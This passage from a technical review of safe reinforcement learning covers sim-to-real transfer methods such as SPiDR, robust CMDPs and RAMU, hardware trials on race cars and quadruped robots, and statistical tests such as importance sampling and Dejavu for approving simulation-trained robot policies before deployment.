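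Training on a wider range of simulator settings may not help either. As and colleagues trained policies for a simulated race car with a throttle setting between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps to between 0.1 and 0.9. The policies broke the limit in the test simulator every time. The test simulator included forces between the tyres and the ground that the training simulator left out, and changing the throttle setting cannot reproduce those forces.

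### SPiDR and the disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, keeps domain randomization but raises the cost of situations in which the simulators disagree. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of simulators with random physical settings and run the current policy in each, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. For each simulator in the batch, draw a further group of $n$ simulators.
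3. At every step, give the whole group the current state and action, and have each member predict the next state.
4. Calculate the variance of the predictions for each component of the state, such as a joint's angle or speed, and add these variances together.
5. Multiply the sum by a weight $\lambda$ and add it to the cost of the step.
6. Train the policy on the increased cost, using any constrained method and the original limit.

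If $s_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state predicted by simulator $i$, the new cost is

$$\tilde c=c+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j})$$

Suppose four simulators with different frictions predict that a braking car will be at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 metres, and agree on everything else. The variance is 0.0125, so a penalty with a weight of 10 adds 0.125 to the cost. A policy that brakes like this 40 times in an episode uses 5 of its cost limit of 25, even if it never hits anything. It can avoid the penalty by braking earlier and more gently, where friction makes less difference.

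SOOPER and LAMBDA also treat disagreement between models as a reason for caution, but they learn their models from recorded experience. SPiDR needs only copies of an existing simulator with different settings. On three tasks, As and colleagues found that eight simulators per group were enough to keep the policy within the limit, and groups of up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

The reasoning behind the penalty starts from a bound that takes distance into account:

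$$C_{\text{real}}\;\le\;C_{\text{sim}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

$C_{\text{real}}$ is the policy's discounted cost in reality, and $C_{\text{sim}}$ is its average discounted cost over the simulators. $D$ is the average distance between simulated and real next states (the *Wasserstein distance*), and $L$ is the fastest rate at which expected future cost can change as the state changes. With a discount of 0.99, a $D$ of one millimetre and an $L$ of 2 per metre, the extra cost in reality is at most about 0.2. A policy that meets the limit with the penalty included also meets it in reality if the penalty is always at least as large as the extra cost that the simulators' errors could add.

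Nobody can measure $D$ without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses disagreement as a substitute. Its guarantee therefore depends on several assumptions:

- At least one policy meets the limit even with the penalty.
- Expected future cost changes gradually with the state. At the top of a staircase it may not, because a centimetre can decide whether the robot falls.
- States stay within a bounded range, and the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators. A real outcome that no simulator could ever produce breaks this assumption.
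- The simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. If they all made the same wrong prediction, the penalty would be zero.
- The weight $\lambda$ is large enough.

Even under these assumptions, the proof that disagreement can replace $D$ leaves a remainder that the disagreement doesn't cover. Its constants also depend on the number of states, which is infinite for a robot. The theory is therefore a good reason to try the penalty, but a designer can't use it to work out what weight would make a particular robot safe.

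Training with a lower cost limit instead would be much simpler, but As and colleagues point out that this adds the same caution in every state, including those the simulator predicts well. The amount of disagreement between simulators varies a great deal from state to state. In a task where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright and the motor pushed hard. SPiDR concentrates its caution on such states.

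### Six tasks with altered physics

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks with five seeds each. In five of the tasks, training varied only the strength of some motors, and the test also changed properties that training had kept fixed. In the sixth, RaceCar, the test used different equations of motion from training.

| Task | What the constraint limits | What changed only in the test |
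|---|---|---|
| CartpoleSwingup | Position of the cart | Pole length |
| WalkerWalk | Joint speeds | Torso length |
| QuadrupedRun | Joint angles | Body density, friction, strength of other motors |
| HumanoidWalk | Joint angles | Friction, strength of the knee motors |
| PointGoal2 | Contact with vases and hazards | Mass, damping |
| RaceCar | Collisions, leaving the arena | Tyre forces, detailed motor behaviour |

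Policies trained in a single simulator and those trained with plain domain randomization broke the limit on all six tasks, whereas SPiDR met it on all of them. SPiDR's return was close to the best achievable in the test simulator on RaceCar and the three walking and running tasks. It also met the limit on a version of CartpoleSwingup where the policy received only greyscale images, although training still used the simulator's exact state to calculate the penalty. As and colleagues then tested the method on two physical machines.

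*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) retested SPiDR with a different learning algorithm. The paper set a cost limit of 10 on PointGoal2 and ran each method in 64 new environments with ten seeds for each.

| Method | Cost in training | Cost in the test | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 9.7 | 29.6 | 91.4 |
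| Domain randomization | 9.6 | 35.9 | 83.2 |
| Robust RL | 9.8 | 24.1 | 12.9 |
| SPiDR | 10.0 | 11.2 | 43.4 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 |

Every method stayed within the limit in training, so the training results would not have warned a designer of the costs of 24 to 36 after the simulator changed. SPiDR avoided most of the increase but ended slightly over the limit, with a spread of ±1.65. It earned about half the return of domain randomization, and Han and Feng note that its agent sometimes stopped moving to avoid cost. The "robust RL" method did badly on both cost and return, but it was designed to handle misleading observations, not changed physics.

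On a driving task with a cost limit of 20, SPiDR met the limit with a cost of 18.5, while domain randomization (21.6) and training in a single simulator (31.0) exceeded it. The returns varied too much to rank the methods by return.

Han and Feng's own method had the lowest cost on both tasks, but it can learn from the test environment. It uses early experience there to estimate which kind of environment it is in, and acts less cautiously as the estimate improves. SPiDR has to be safe from the first step without this information.

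The experimenter chooses the change in all of these tests, and that choice strongly affects the result. When Han and Feng increased the difference between training and test from mild to high, costs generally rose and returns fell. A small enough change would leave most policies within the limit, and a large enough one would make any method fail. In PointGoal2, As and colleagues made the robot at most 5% heavier and reduced its damping by up to 40%. These errors are plausible, but nobody knows whether a real robot would differ from its simulator in the same ways. RaceCar is probably the most realistic of the six tests, because real gaps often come from something the simulator omits.

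The experimenter may also tune the penalty to the test environment. Tangri and Calliess did this for each of three other pairs of simulators, with a running robot, a Point robot and a small frozen-lake grid, and SPiDR stayed safe on all three over 20 seeds. A designer can't tune a penalty to a real environment without taking risks in it. As and colleagues suggest starting with a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost and lowering the weight as results come in from the real system, but the first trial is then safe only if the starting weight is high enough.

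### Robust CMDPs and RAMU

A stricter approach is to require safety in the worst simulator instead of the average one. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) defines the *robust CMDP*, which looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_c(\pi,P)\le d$$

where $\mathcal U$ is a set of possible dynamics, and $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the return and cost under dynamics $P$. If the real dynamics belong to the set, a policy that satisfies this constraint is feasible in reality. In the earlier example with three floors, the policy would have to bring its cost on the slippery floor down from 55 to 25. It would then probably use only a fraction of the permitted cost on the other floors and give up reward there. This is the price of robustness, and it grows with the size of the set.

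Robust CMDPs are also hard to solve. The worst dynamics depend on the policy, so the learner has to find them again whenever the policy changes. The worst dynamics for cost may also differ from the worst for reward. For example, a slippery floor might cause the most collisions, while weak motors might reduce the return most.

According to *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even evaluating a policy is NP-hard for general sets of dynamics, meaning that no efficient method is known. Researchers therefore often use *rectangular* sets, in which the worst case can differ independently for every state and action. These sets make the calculation manageable but may include impossible combinations, such as a floor that is slippery only where the robot needs to brake, when the real floor is equally slippery everywhere. Protecting against such combinations makes the policy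 more cautious than necessary.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) developed a method for robust CMDPs that, according to As and colleagues, guarantees both safety and a near-optimal return. It uses the *epigraph form* of the problem, which turns the return into a second constraint. For a given target return, the learner looks for a policy that minimises the larger of two amounts, how far its worst-case return is below the target and how far its worst-case cost is over the limit. If both can reach zero, the target is achievable and the learner can try a higher one. As and colleagues regard this as notable theoretical progress, but they chose domain randomization for SPiDR because it scales better and fits existing training software.

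*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduces RAMU, a compromise between using the average case and using the worst case. At every step, RAMU considers a range of possible dynamics and gives more weight to the bad ones. For example, if five possible models lead to expected future costs of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 45, the average is 20 and the worst case is 45. RAMU could use the average of the worst two, which is 31.5. For reward, it likewise gives more weight to models that predict low returns.

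RAMU needs data from only one training environment, so a designer without an adjustable simulator can still use it. Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU solves a type of robust problem in which an opponent may change the models' probabilities within limits. The proof doesn't cover dynamics outside the chosen range, which may be why As and colleagues describe RAMU as having no formal safety guarantee.

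In at least one comparison, a full worst-case method's extra caution seems to have reduced reward only slightly. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) tested such a method against RAMU. The worst-case method was safe in 87% of the test environments and RAMU in 80%, but RAMU earned slightly more reward. Neither was safe in all of them, since a guarantee for one set of dynamics doesn't extend to every environment an experimenter might choose. In the SPiDR experiments, RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the cartpole, walker, quadruped and humanoid tasks, but it broke the limit on RaceCar and did much worse there overall.

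### New layouts, tasks and constraints

A policy can also face a new layout of obstacles while the physics stays the same. The lava test in AI Safety Gridworlds showed that an agent trained on a single map can fail badly on a new one. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) examined how the number of training maps affects how often agents have a catastrophe in new layouts, using lava grids and CoinRun, a platform game. Agents solved new layouts more often in one version of the grid than in another, yet their rates of catastrophe were similar. An agent's success at reaching the goal in new layouts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its safety there directly.

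When the task changes but the hazards stay the same, the agent can reuse what it has learned about safety. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to recognise danger in one set of tasks and used it to restrict the agent's actions in new ones. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a robot hand, the agent had substantially fewer accidents, such as falls and dropped objects, than with earlier methods. It still learned each new task by trial and error, so the test measured safety during further training, not the safety of a finished policy.

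*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) separates safety from the task more completely. It trains a *guide* in a controlled environment where accidents do no harm. The guide is trained on costs, without the task reward, and then helps another agent learn the real task safely. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) write that earlier transfer methods were safe only if the new environment preserved the dynamics that matter for safety. They aimed to remove this condition, and in their experiments the policies remained safe after the dynamics changed.

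Disturbing a guide's actions during training can make it more robust, because it learns to recover from movements it didn't intend. *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (2024) found that guides trained this way tended to have lower worst-case costs without performing worse overall. In difficult new environments, some of them allowed a completely safe transfer, while guides trained without disturbances did not.

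Sometimes a designer wants to add a safety requirement to a policy that already performs well without one, instead of training a new policy from scratch. To imitate this on the hardest level of four CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues trained unconstrained PPO for half the usual number of steps, then trained constrained methods from the resulting policy for the other half.

Training first without the constraint helped only on Walker Pathway. Agents constrained from the start became too cautious on that task and left much of their permitted cost unused, while agents that first learned to walk without the constraint made better use of the limit. Point Goal and Humanoid Height showed no benefit. On Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS ended over the limit. The robot arm had first learned to reach its targets through the hazards, and most methods didn't correct this in the remaining steps.

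## Trials on physical robots

A physical robot differs from its simulator in ways that no experimenter chose, so trials on real machines are the most direct evidence about the sim-to-real gap. But every trial takes staff time and can break the robot, so experimenters run few of them.

### SPiDR on a race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues trained SPiDR policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot.

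The car had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles and staying inside a rectangular arena. Hitting an obstacle had a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed of a crash quadrupled its cost. A motion-capture system recorded the car's position and orientation, which made it possible to calculate the cost of each real run.

The Go1 had to follow commands to walk, step sideways and turn. The cost was 1 on any time step in which a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, because extreme leg movements can make the legs hit each other and cause a fall or serious damage. As and colleagues chose this constraint partly because the real robot measures its joint angles accurately.

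Each setting had five policies, trained with different seeds. Each policy ran five times on the car or ten times on the Go1, for a total of about 25 runs per setting on the car and 50 on the Go1. All the Go1 policies received the same sequences of commands.

Policies trained with domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. SPiDR, which adds a penalty where randomized simulators give different results, met the limit on both. The result on the Go1 was the same when As and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm, SAC, with PPO.

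The extra caution reduced reward only slightly. On the car, SPiDR got more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from the simulator to the robot.

RAMU, the method that gives more weight to bad dynamics, followed the commands in 12% of its Go1 trials (±4.8 percentage points) and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies never fell. However, RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in a single simulator, without domain randomization, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed. They suggest combining RAMU with domain randomization. The trials are therefore stronger evidence against RAMU as published than against its way of handling risk.

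They also tried a simpler remedy on the car, training with a lower cost limit. Training in simulation with limits of 7.5 and 0 reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm never found a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation, so this comparison partly reflects how hard it is to train with a limit of zero.

SPiDR's success depended on the weight of its penalty, which As and colleagues tuned on the robots by lowering it from a high value until the measured cost was close to the limit. On the car they tested weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 kept the cost within the limit with a good return. This procedure can select a weight whose true cost is slightly over the limit, because the search stops if a few lucky runs make that weight look acceptable. New trials with the chosen weight would be a fairer test.

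### A quadruped in ten real rooms

In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2023) tested a camera-guided robot that had to cross furnished rooms. It had two policies, one for reaching the target and one for avoiding obstacles. Before each action, a neural network predicted how close the robot would later come to an obstacle. If the predicted distance was too small, the avoidance policy took over, an arrangement called a *shield*.

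Training began in 500 simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture and continued in 1,000 with realistic layouts. This second stage is the "Lab" of the title, though it was also simulated in this experiment. Hsu and colleagues used its results to calculate a guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the robot would avoid collisions in at least 70.8% of new rooms of the same kind.

Researchers tested a safe reinforcement learning method and two comparison methods on a Ghost Spirit quadruped, running each three times at each of ten indoor locations at Princeton University. The main method predicts the distance to obstacles, while SQRL, one of the comparison methods, predicts the probability of a collision. The other comparison method had no safety mechanism.

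| Method | Collision-free in simulation | Collision-free on the robot | Collisions in 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield based on distance | 79.4% | 86.7% | 4 |
| SQRL | 71.3% | 66.7% | 10 |
| No safety mechanism | 36.7% | 43.3% | 17 |

The simulated tests ranked the three methods correctly and came within about seven percentage points of each real result. The close agreement is partly luck, because 30 trials give only a rough estimate. The shielded robot had four collisions, so the 95% interval for its true collision-free rate runs from about 69% to 96%. If the shield and SQRL were equally safe, a gap at least as large as the one observed between them would still occur by chance about one time in eight. The shield's advantage over the method without any safety mechanism is much too large to attribute to chance.

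Hsu and colleagues regard the result as validating their guarantee. The result is consistent with the guarantee, but the guarantee covers rooms drawn at random from the same source as the training rooms, whereas the experimenters chose the ten locations because they resembled those rooms.

The shield could also be too restrictive. In one cluttered room, it kept steering the robot away from the centre, and in all three trials the robot avoided collisions but did not reach the target. With a smaller safety margin, it reached the target. In simulation, however, removing the margin during training led to more violations, so no single setting suited every room.

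### Learning on the robot itself

A robot that learns in the real world avoids the sim-to-real gap, but its mistakes can damage the hardware. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes training Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, and reports that a poor policy can make it fall and that falls quickly damage it.

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained the same kind of robot with a Lagrangian version of SAC. The constraint limited the body's tilt to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. The team alternated between training a policy for walking forwards and one for walking backwards, so that one could bring the robot back when the other had taken it to the edge of the training area.

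The robot learned both gaits in about an hour and a half. Each policy took about 60,000 training steps, less than 1% of the 10 million used for Safety Gym's simplest robots. Two of the three runs on flat ground needed no human help, and in the third, the robot had to be rescued from a corner twice. An earlier system had required hundreds of interventions in a single run.

The robot could stand up by itself, so a run without human help may still have included falls. Getting up took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole training episode, so avoiding falls also saved time. Ha and colleagues report that the constraint greatly reduced falls, but it could not rule them out because it applied to the average margin below the tilt limit. If the robot is tilted forwards by 5 degrees in nine episodes and lies at 90 degrees in the tenth, its margins below the 15-degree limit are 10 degrees nine times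 and −75 degrees once. The average is 1.5 degrees, which satisfies the constraint.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a race car that had to get past three tyres. SOOPER hands control to a cautious policy when the predicted cost is too high. This policy came from a simulator, and the car then improved on it using its own real runs. Over five seeds, the average cost measured on the car stayed within the limit throughout learning, while the reward roughly doubled. The test was demanding because the car made 60 decisions per second, with delays in both its motors and its position measurements.

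Another way to limit the risk is to train policies entirely in simulation and use the real robot only to choose among them. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) proposed a method that starts with a varied collection of simulated policies. After each trial on the robot, the method updates its predictions of how well and how safely the other policies would work, then picks the next one to try.

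### Constraints checked only in simulation

A policy trained under constraints can make a real robot walk well even if nobody has measured whether the robot satisfies those constraints. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies for several legged robots under 11 constraints. Six limited the probability of events such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground. The other five limited average values, such as how fast the feet slid.

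A random initial policy breaks many of these limits, so the method first loosens each broken limit until the current policy just meets it, then tightens it as the policy improves. The constraints replaced most of the usual reward tuning. Three reward terms were enough, where earlier systems had needed more than ten, and a designer who wanted the feet to rise at least 10 centimetres could enter that number as a limit.

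The trained policies worked on real robots without further training. But As and colleagues point out that the study assessed constraint satisfaction in simulation, and that its constraints mainly shaped the style of walking. Some of these constraints would also be hard to check on the robot. Joint angles are easy to read, but according to Kim and colleagues, the robot's sensors don't directly measure body height, body contact or foot clearance.

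The training procedure adds another gap because the constraints apply to a "teacher" policy that can see those hidden quantities in the simulator. The robot runs a "student" policy, which learns to copy the teacher using only the robot's own sensor readings. Nothing in the student's training enforces the constraints, so a copying error could violate them even if the simulator were perfect.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) combined a learned walking policy with a planner that finds movements that lead to the goal without a collision. In controlled tests before the hardware trial, the robot still reached its goal 99% of the time under the strongest disturbances, but it did so safely only 81% of the time. The real quadruped then completed a course of poles and a slope in 17.9 seconds with the learned walking policy and 58.6 seconds with a conventional controller. These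 times show that the system works on hardware, but they don't measure how often the robot would hit a pole.

### What a run of successes can show

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ trials in a row all succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with $n$ successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

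$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Each SPiDR policy completed ten trials on the Go1 without a fall, so a designer who deployed one of them could rule out only fall rates above 26%. Pooling the 50 trials of the five policies lowers this limit to 5.8%, but that figure describes the average policy. The trials were also not fully independent, because runs of the same policy share its weaknesses and all the policies followed the same commands. A designer who plans to train a new policy needs to know how often the method produces a bad one. Only five policies were tested, so up to 45% of newly trained policies could be bad.

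Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure, or about 25 hours at five minutes per trial, including resetting the robot. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 470 trials. Even a 1% failure rate may be far too high for a robot that will make thousands of trips.

A limit on expected cost doesn't avoid this problem. If a robot's normal runs have a cost of 10, but one run in 100 ends in a crash with a cost of 3,000, its expected cost is about 40, well above a limit of 25. But ten trials would have a 90% chance of including no crash, and the measured average would then be 10.

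### How far the hardware supports the simulated tests

The hardware trials agree with the main result of the sim-to-sim tests, that a policy can meet its limit in the simulator that trained it, or in a range of randomized ones, and break it elsewhere. In the tests by As and colleagues, domain randomization failed this way in all six altered simulators and on both robots, while SPiDR met the limit in all eight cases. For the trials in furnished rooms, simulated tests also ranked the methods correctly by safety.

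The exception is RAMU, which had performed about as well as SPiDR on four simulated tasks, including one with a running quadruped. The Go1 fell in most of its trials with RAMU. The simulated and physical tasks differed, so the results don't conflict, but a designer who saw only the good sim-to-sim scores would have had little warning of the falls. Tests in altered simulators therefore seem more useful for finding unsafe policies than for confirming that a policy is safe.

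The real trials also took place in favourable conditions. The race cars got their positions from motion capture, and Hsu and colleagues gave their robot the exact distance and direction to its target before each trial. Short trials provide little evidence about wear, either. Motors weaken and joints loosen with use, so a robot that passed its tests when new may behave differently after a year.

None of these trials counted contact with a person as a cost. Unlike the tyres and furniture, people move and react to what the robot does. Ray and colleagues expected situations involving people to be among the hardest to simulate, and the hardware trials have not tested safety in those situations.

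## Statistical tests of a simulation-trained policy before deployment

Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure, and sometimes it is too dangerous to run the policy on the robot at all. Suppose a warehouse robot already works safely under one policy, the *baseline*, and its designer has trained a replacement, the *candidate*, in a simulator. The candidate meets the cost limit in simulation, but As and colleagues found that policies that did so still exceeded the limit on both of the robots they used. The designer has to decide whether to deploy the candidate before ever running it on the robot. The only evidence from the real robot is the log of the baseline's work, which records what happened whenever the baseline acted as the candidate would have.

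### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates the candidate's cost from such a log. If the robot makes one choice per episode, between a shortcut and a detour, each logged episode is weighted by the candidate's probability of taking the logged action divided by the baseline's.

| Route | Baseline's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Average cost in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
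| Shortcut | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 10 |
| Detour | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 2 |

In 1,000 logged episodes, the robot takes the shortcut about 200 times and the detour about 800 times. The unweighted average cost is 3.6, which is the average for the baseline. With the weights, the shortcuts contribute 200 × 2.5 × 10 = 5,000 and the detours 800 × 0.625 × 2 = 1,000, so the weighted average, which estimates the candidate's cost, is 6. If the limit is 5, the baseline is safe but the candidate isn't. The designer learns this from real costs and the two policies' known probabilities, without using the simulator.

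The method fails if the baseline never does something that the candidate would do. If the baseline always took the detour, the only weight would be 0.5, and the estimate would be 1 instead of 6. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that such gaps can only lower the estimate. Underestimating return is harmless for a designer who wants a guaranteed minimum, but underestimating cost makes a dangerous policy look safe. The baseline therefore has to act randomly enough for its log to cover everything the candidate might do.

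Longer episodes are much harder to evaluate, because the weight of an episode is the product of the ratios at all its steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions, in which the baseline picks an action at random and the candidate always picks the same one. Every matching action doubles the weight, and a single mismatch makes it zero. With 20 steps, only about one logged episode in a million matches, and its weight is about a million. A log of 10,000 episodes would almost certainly give an estimate of zero, although anyone could work out the candidate's cost from what each action does.

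The weights stay manageable only if the two policies are very similar. A ratio of 1.001 at every step multiplies to about 2.7 over 1,000 steps, while a ratio of 1.01 gives about 21,000. *Per-decision* importance sampling, from Precup, Sutton and Singh's *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000), helps somewhat because it weights each step's cost only by the ratios for actions up to that step, since later actions can't have caused it.

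An estimate also needs a margin of error, which is hard to calculate when a few weights are enormous. Thomas and colleagues show the problem on a 20-step version of Mountain Car, where the true return lies between 0 and 1. The weighted returns of 100,000 logged episodes averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316, and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. A standard bound, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower limit of −5.8 million on the candidate's return. Their own bound, which first caps the large values, gave a lower limit of 0.154.

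Confirming a small improvement can still take a lot of data. In an advertising simulator built from a company's website records, the old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million logged episodes to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better.

### High-confidence policy improvement

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used this bound to decide whether to deploy a new policy. Their method uses one fifth of the log to find a promising candidate and the other four fifths to test it. The candidate replaces the baseline only if the lower bound on its return reaches a level the designer chose beforehand.

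The method splits its data because a search over many policies will find some that look good by luck. If the designer tested two unsafe policies on the same data, and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%. The method therefore tests only one candidate on the reserved data.

On Mountain Car, the method improved the policy with 900 logged episodes when it used the exact bound. With an approximate bound, based on repeatedly resampling the log, it needed as few as 50. Approximate bounds can be wrong more often than the designer allows, but in these experiments they stayed within the allowed 5%. The share of unsafe policies that passed was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on the other two tasks. The exact bound was far more conservative than necessary.

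The guarantee covers one round of testing, but a robot in service may go through many. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" (ICML 2015) gave an upper bound of $2\delta$ on the chance of deploying at least one unsafe policy over $k$ rounds, where $\delta$ is the error probability allowed per round. Its errata (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, this reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so there is no longer any guarantee. The version that Thomas and colleagues recommend in practice also keeps test data from earlier rounds. Because those data influence later candidates, its guarantee holds exactly only until the policy first changes.

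### How Dejavu decides

Tangri and Calliess designed Dejavu to keep one guarantee over an unlimited series of updates. Its candidates come from a simulator, so it can use all the real data for testing. Each update works as follows:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and penalising differences from it. Then freeze the candidate.
2. Let the baseline carry on working, and record its episodes.
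3. Weight the logged costs by per-decision importance sampling, with a cap on the weights. In the experiments the cap was about 2.7.
4. After each batch of episodes, calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost.
5. Deploy the candidate as soon as the bound, plus an allowance for costs after the recording ends, is within the cost limit. If the data budget runs out first, or success within it looks unlikely, reject the candidate.

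An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a number of episodes fixed in advance. A designer who checks it after every batch and stops at the first good result gets many chances to be wrong. Dejavu's bound stays valid whenever the designer stops. It comes from imaginary bets against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. Suppose the designer rescales the weighted costs so that the largest possible is 1, and the cost limit becomes 0.3. The betting starts with a capital of 1, and each episode multiplies the capital by

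$$1+\lambda\,(0.3-Y)$$

where $Y$ is the episode's weighted cost and $\lambda$ is a stake chosen before the episode. With a stake of 0.5, a cost of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.1 and a cost of 0.7 multiplies it by 0.8. If the candidate's true average is above 0.3, the bets lose money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A capital of 20 is therefore enough to approve the candidate with an error level of 5%. If every episode had a cost of 0.1, this would take 32 episodes.

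*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), which uses simulators in tests of this kind, notes that the stake is the only part of the test left to design. A badly chosen stake makes the test slower but no less valid.

### An error budget for endless updates

If every test had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, a robot that was updated enough times would probably receive an unsafe policy eventually. Dejavu instead divides a fixed error budget among all future tests. The first baseline's tests share half of the budget, the second baseline's tests share a sixth, the third's share a twelfth, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many baselines there are. With the budget of 0.075 that Tangri and Calliess used, the first three shares are 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625.

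Shares this small would soon make approval very slow, so a successful test passes its error allowance on to the next baseline's tests. This doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the newly deployed policy is safe, the test made no error, so its allowance is still unused. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests can't make it fail again. After a long run of approvals, each test's error level is about 0.048 instead of shrinking towards zero.

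The error allowance for a failed test can't be reused, but the next candidate can be tested on the same log. The chance of ever deploying a policy over the cost limit is at most 10%, including 2.5% for the possibility that the original baseline was unsafe.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The cost of a single step has a known maximum.
- The initial baseline is safe, or has passed a similar test on its own real episodes.
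- The importance weights never exceed the cap. Capping a weight lowers the estimated cost, which is the dangerous direction.
- The designer never uses the current baseline's real data, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose a candidate.
- Episodes are independent, start from the same range of situations, and take place in an environment that doesn't change.

A designer could easily break the rule about real data without noticing. If a candidate fails, the designer may use the log to find and correct the simulator's errors. Testing the next candidate on the same log would then mean testing it on data that helped shape it, which Thomas and colleagues avoided by splitting their data.

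### Simulator quality and the number of episodes

Dejavu's upper bound remains valid even with a bad simulator, because it contains only real costs and known action probabilities. However, a bad simulator can produce worse candidates. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and a candidate has a cost of 3 in simulation. Its real cost might be 3.2 if the simulator is good, which leaves a safety margin of 1.8, or 4.6 if the simulator is optimistic, which leaves 0.4. If the real cost is 6, the candidate exceeds the limit and could pass the test only by error. The dynamics-error bound limits how far real cost can exceed simulated cost, so it also limits how much a poor simulator can reduce the margin.

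The margin has a large effect on the data needed. Let $s$ be the margin, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the weighted cost from episode to episode, and $\alpha$ the error level. When this variation is the main difficulty and the cost limit is small compared with the largest possible weighted cost, Tangri and Calliess show that well-chosen bets need on average at most about

$$4\,\ln\frac1\alpha\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right)$$

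episodes. They also prove that no choice of bets within the test's limits can need less than about half as many. The table uses an error level of 0.05.

| Spread divided by margin | At least | At most, with ideal bets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 310 |
| 10 | 610 | 1,210 |
| 20 | 2,400 | 4,810 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many episodes. In the example with a limit of 5, the optimistic simulator's candidate would need about 20 times as many episodes as the good simulator's candidate if the two candidates' costs varied equally.

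The upper figures are somewhat optimistic, since the ideal bets depend on the margin and the spread, which nobody knows beforehand. The actual test estimates its bets as it runs, and Tangri and Calliess don't calculate how many extra episodes that takes. The possibility of very large costs can also lengthen the test, even if they never occur. In their experiment with a running robot, the limit was 5 but the cap allowed a weighted cost of up to 272 per episode. A candidate with a margin of 1 would then need about 1,600 episodes on average, even if its measured cost never varied, because the test has to allow for rare, very large costs.

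*The Certification Exponent* (2026) proves a lower limit on the number of episodes that any sound test needs to approve a replacement policy from logs as they arrive. If an average episode provides 0.01 units of evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, approval at an error level of 0.05 takes at least 300 episodes. The paper points out that existing tests reduce each episode to a single number, so a test that used more of the log might need fewer episodes. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls high-confidence evaluation from logs "relatively underdeveloped".

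The number of episodes matters less than in trials of the candidate policy, because the baseline would have run these episodes anyway. Collecting them takes time and means losing the reward that a better policy would have earned meanwhile, but it adds no risk.

### Tests that run the candidate

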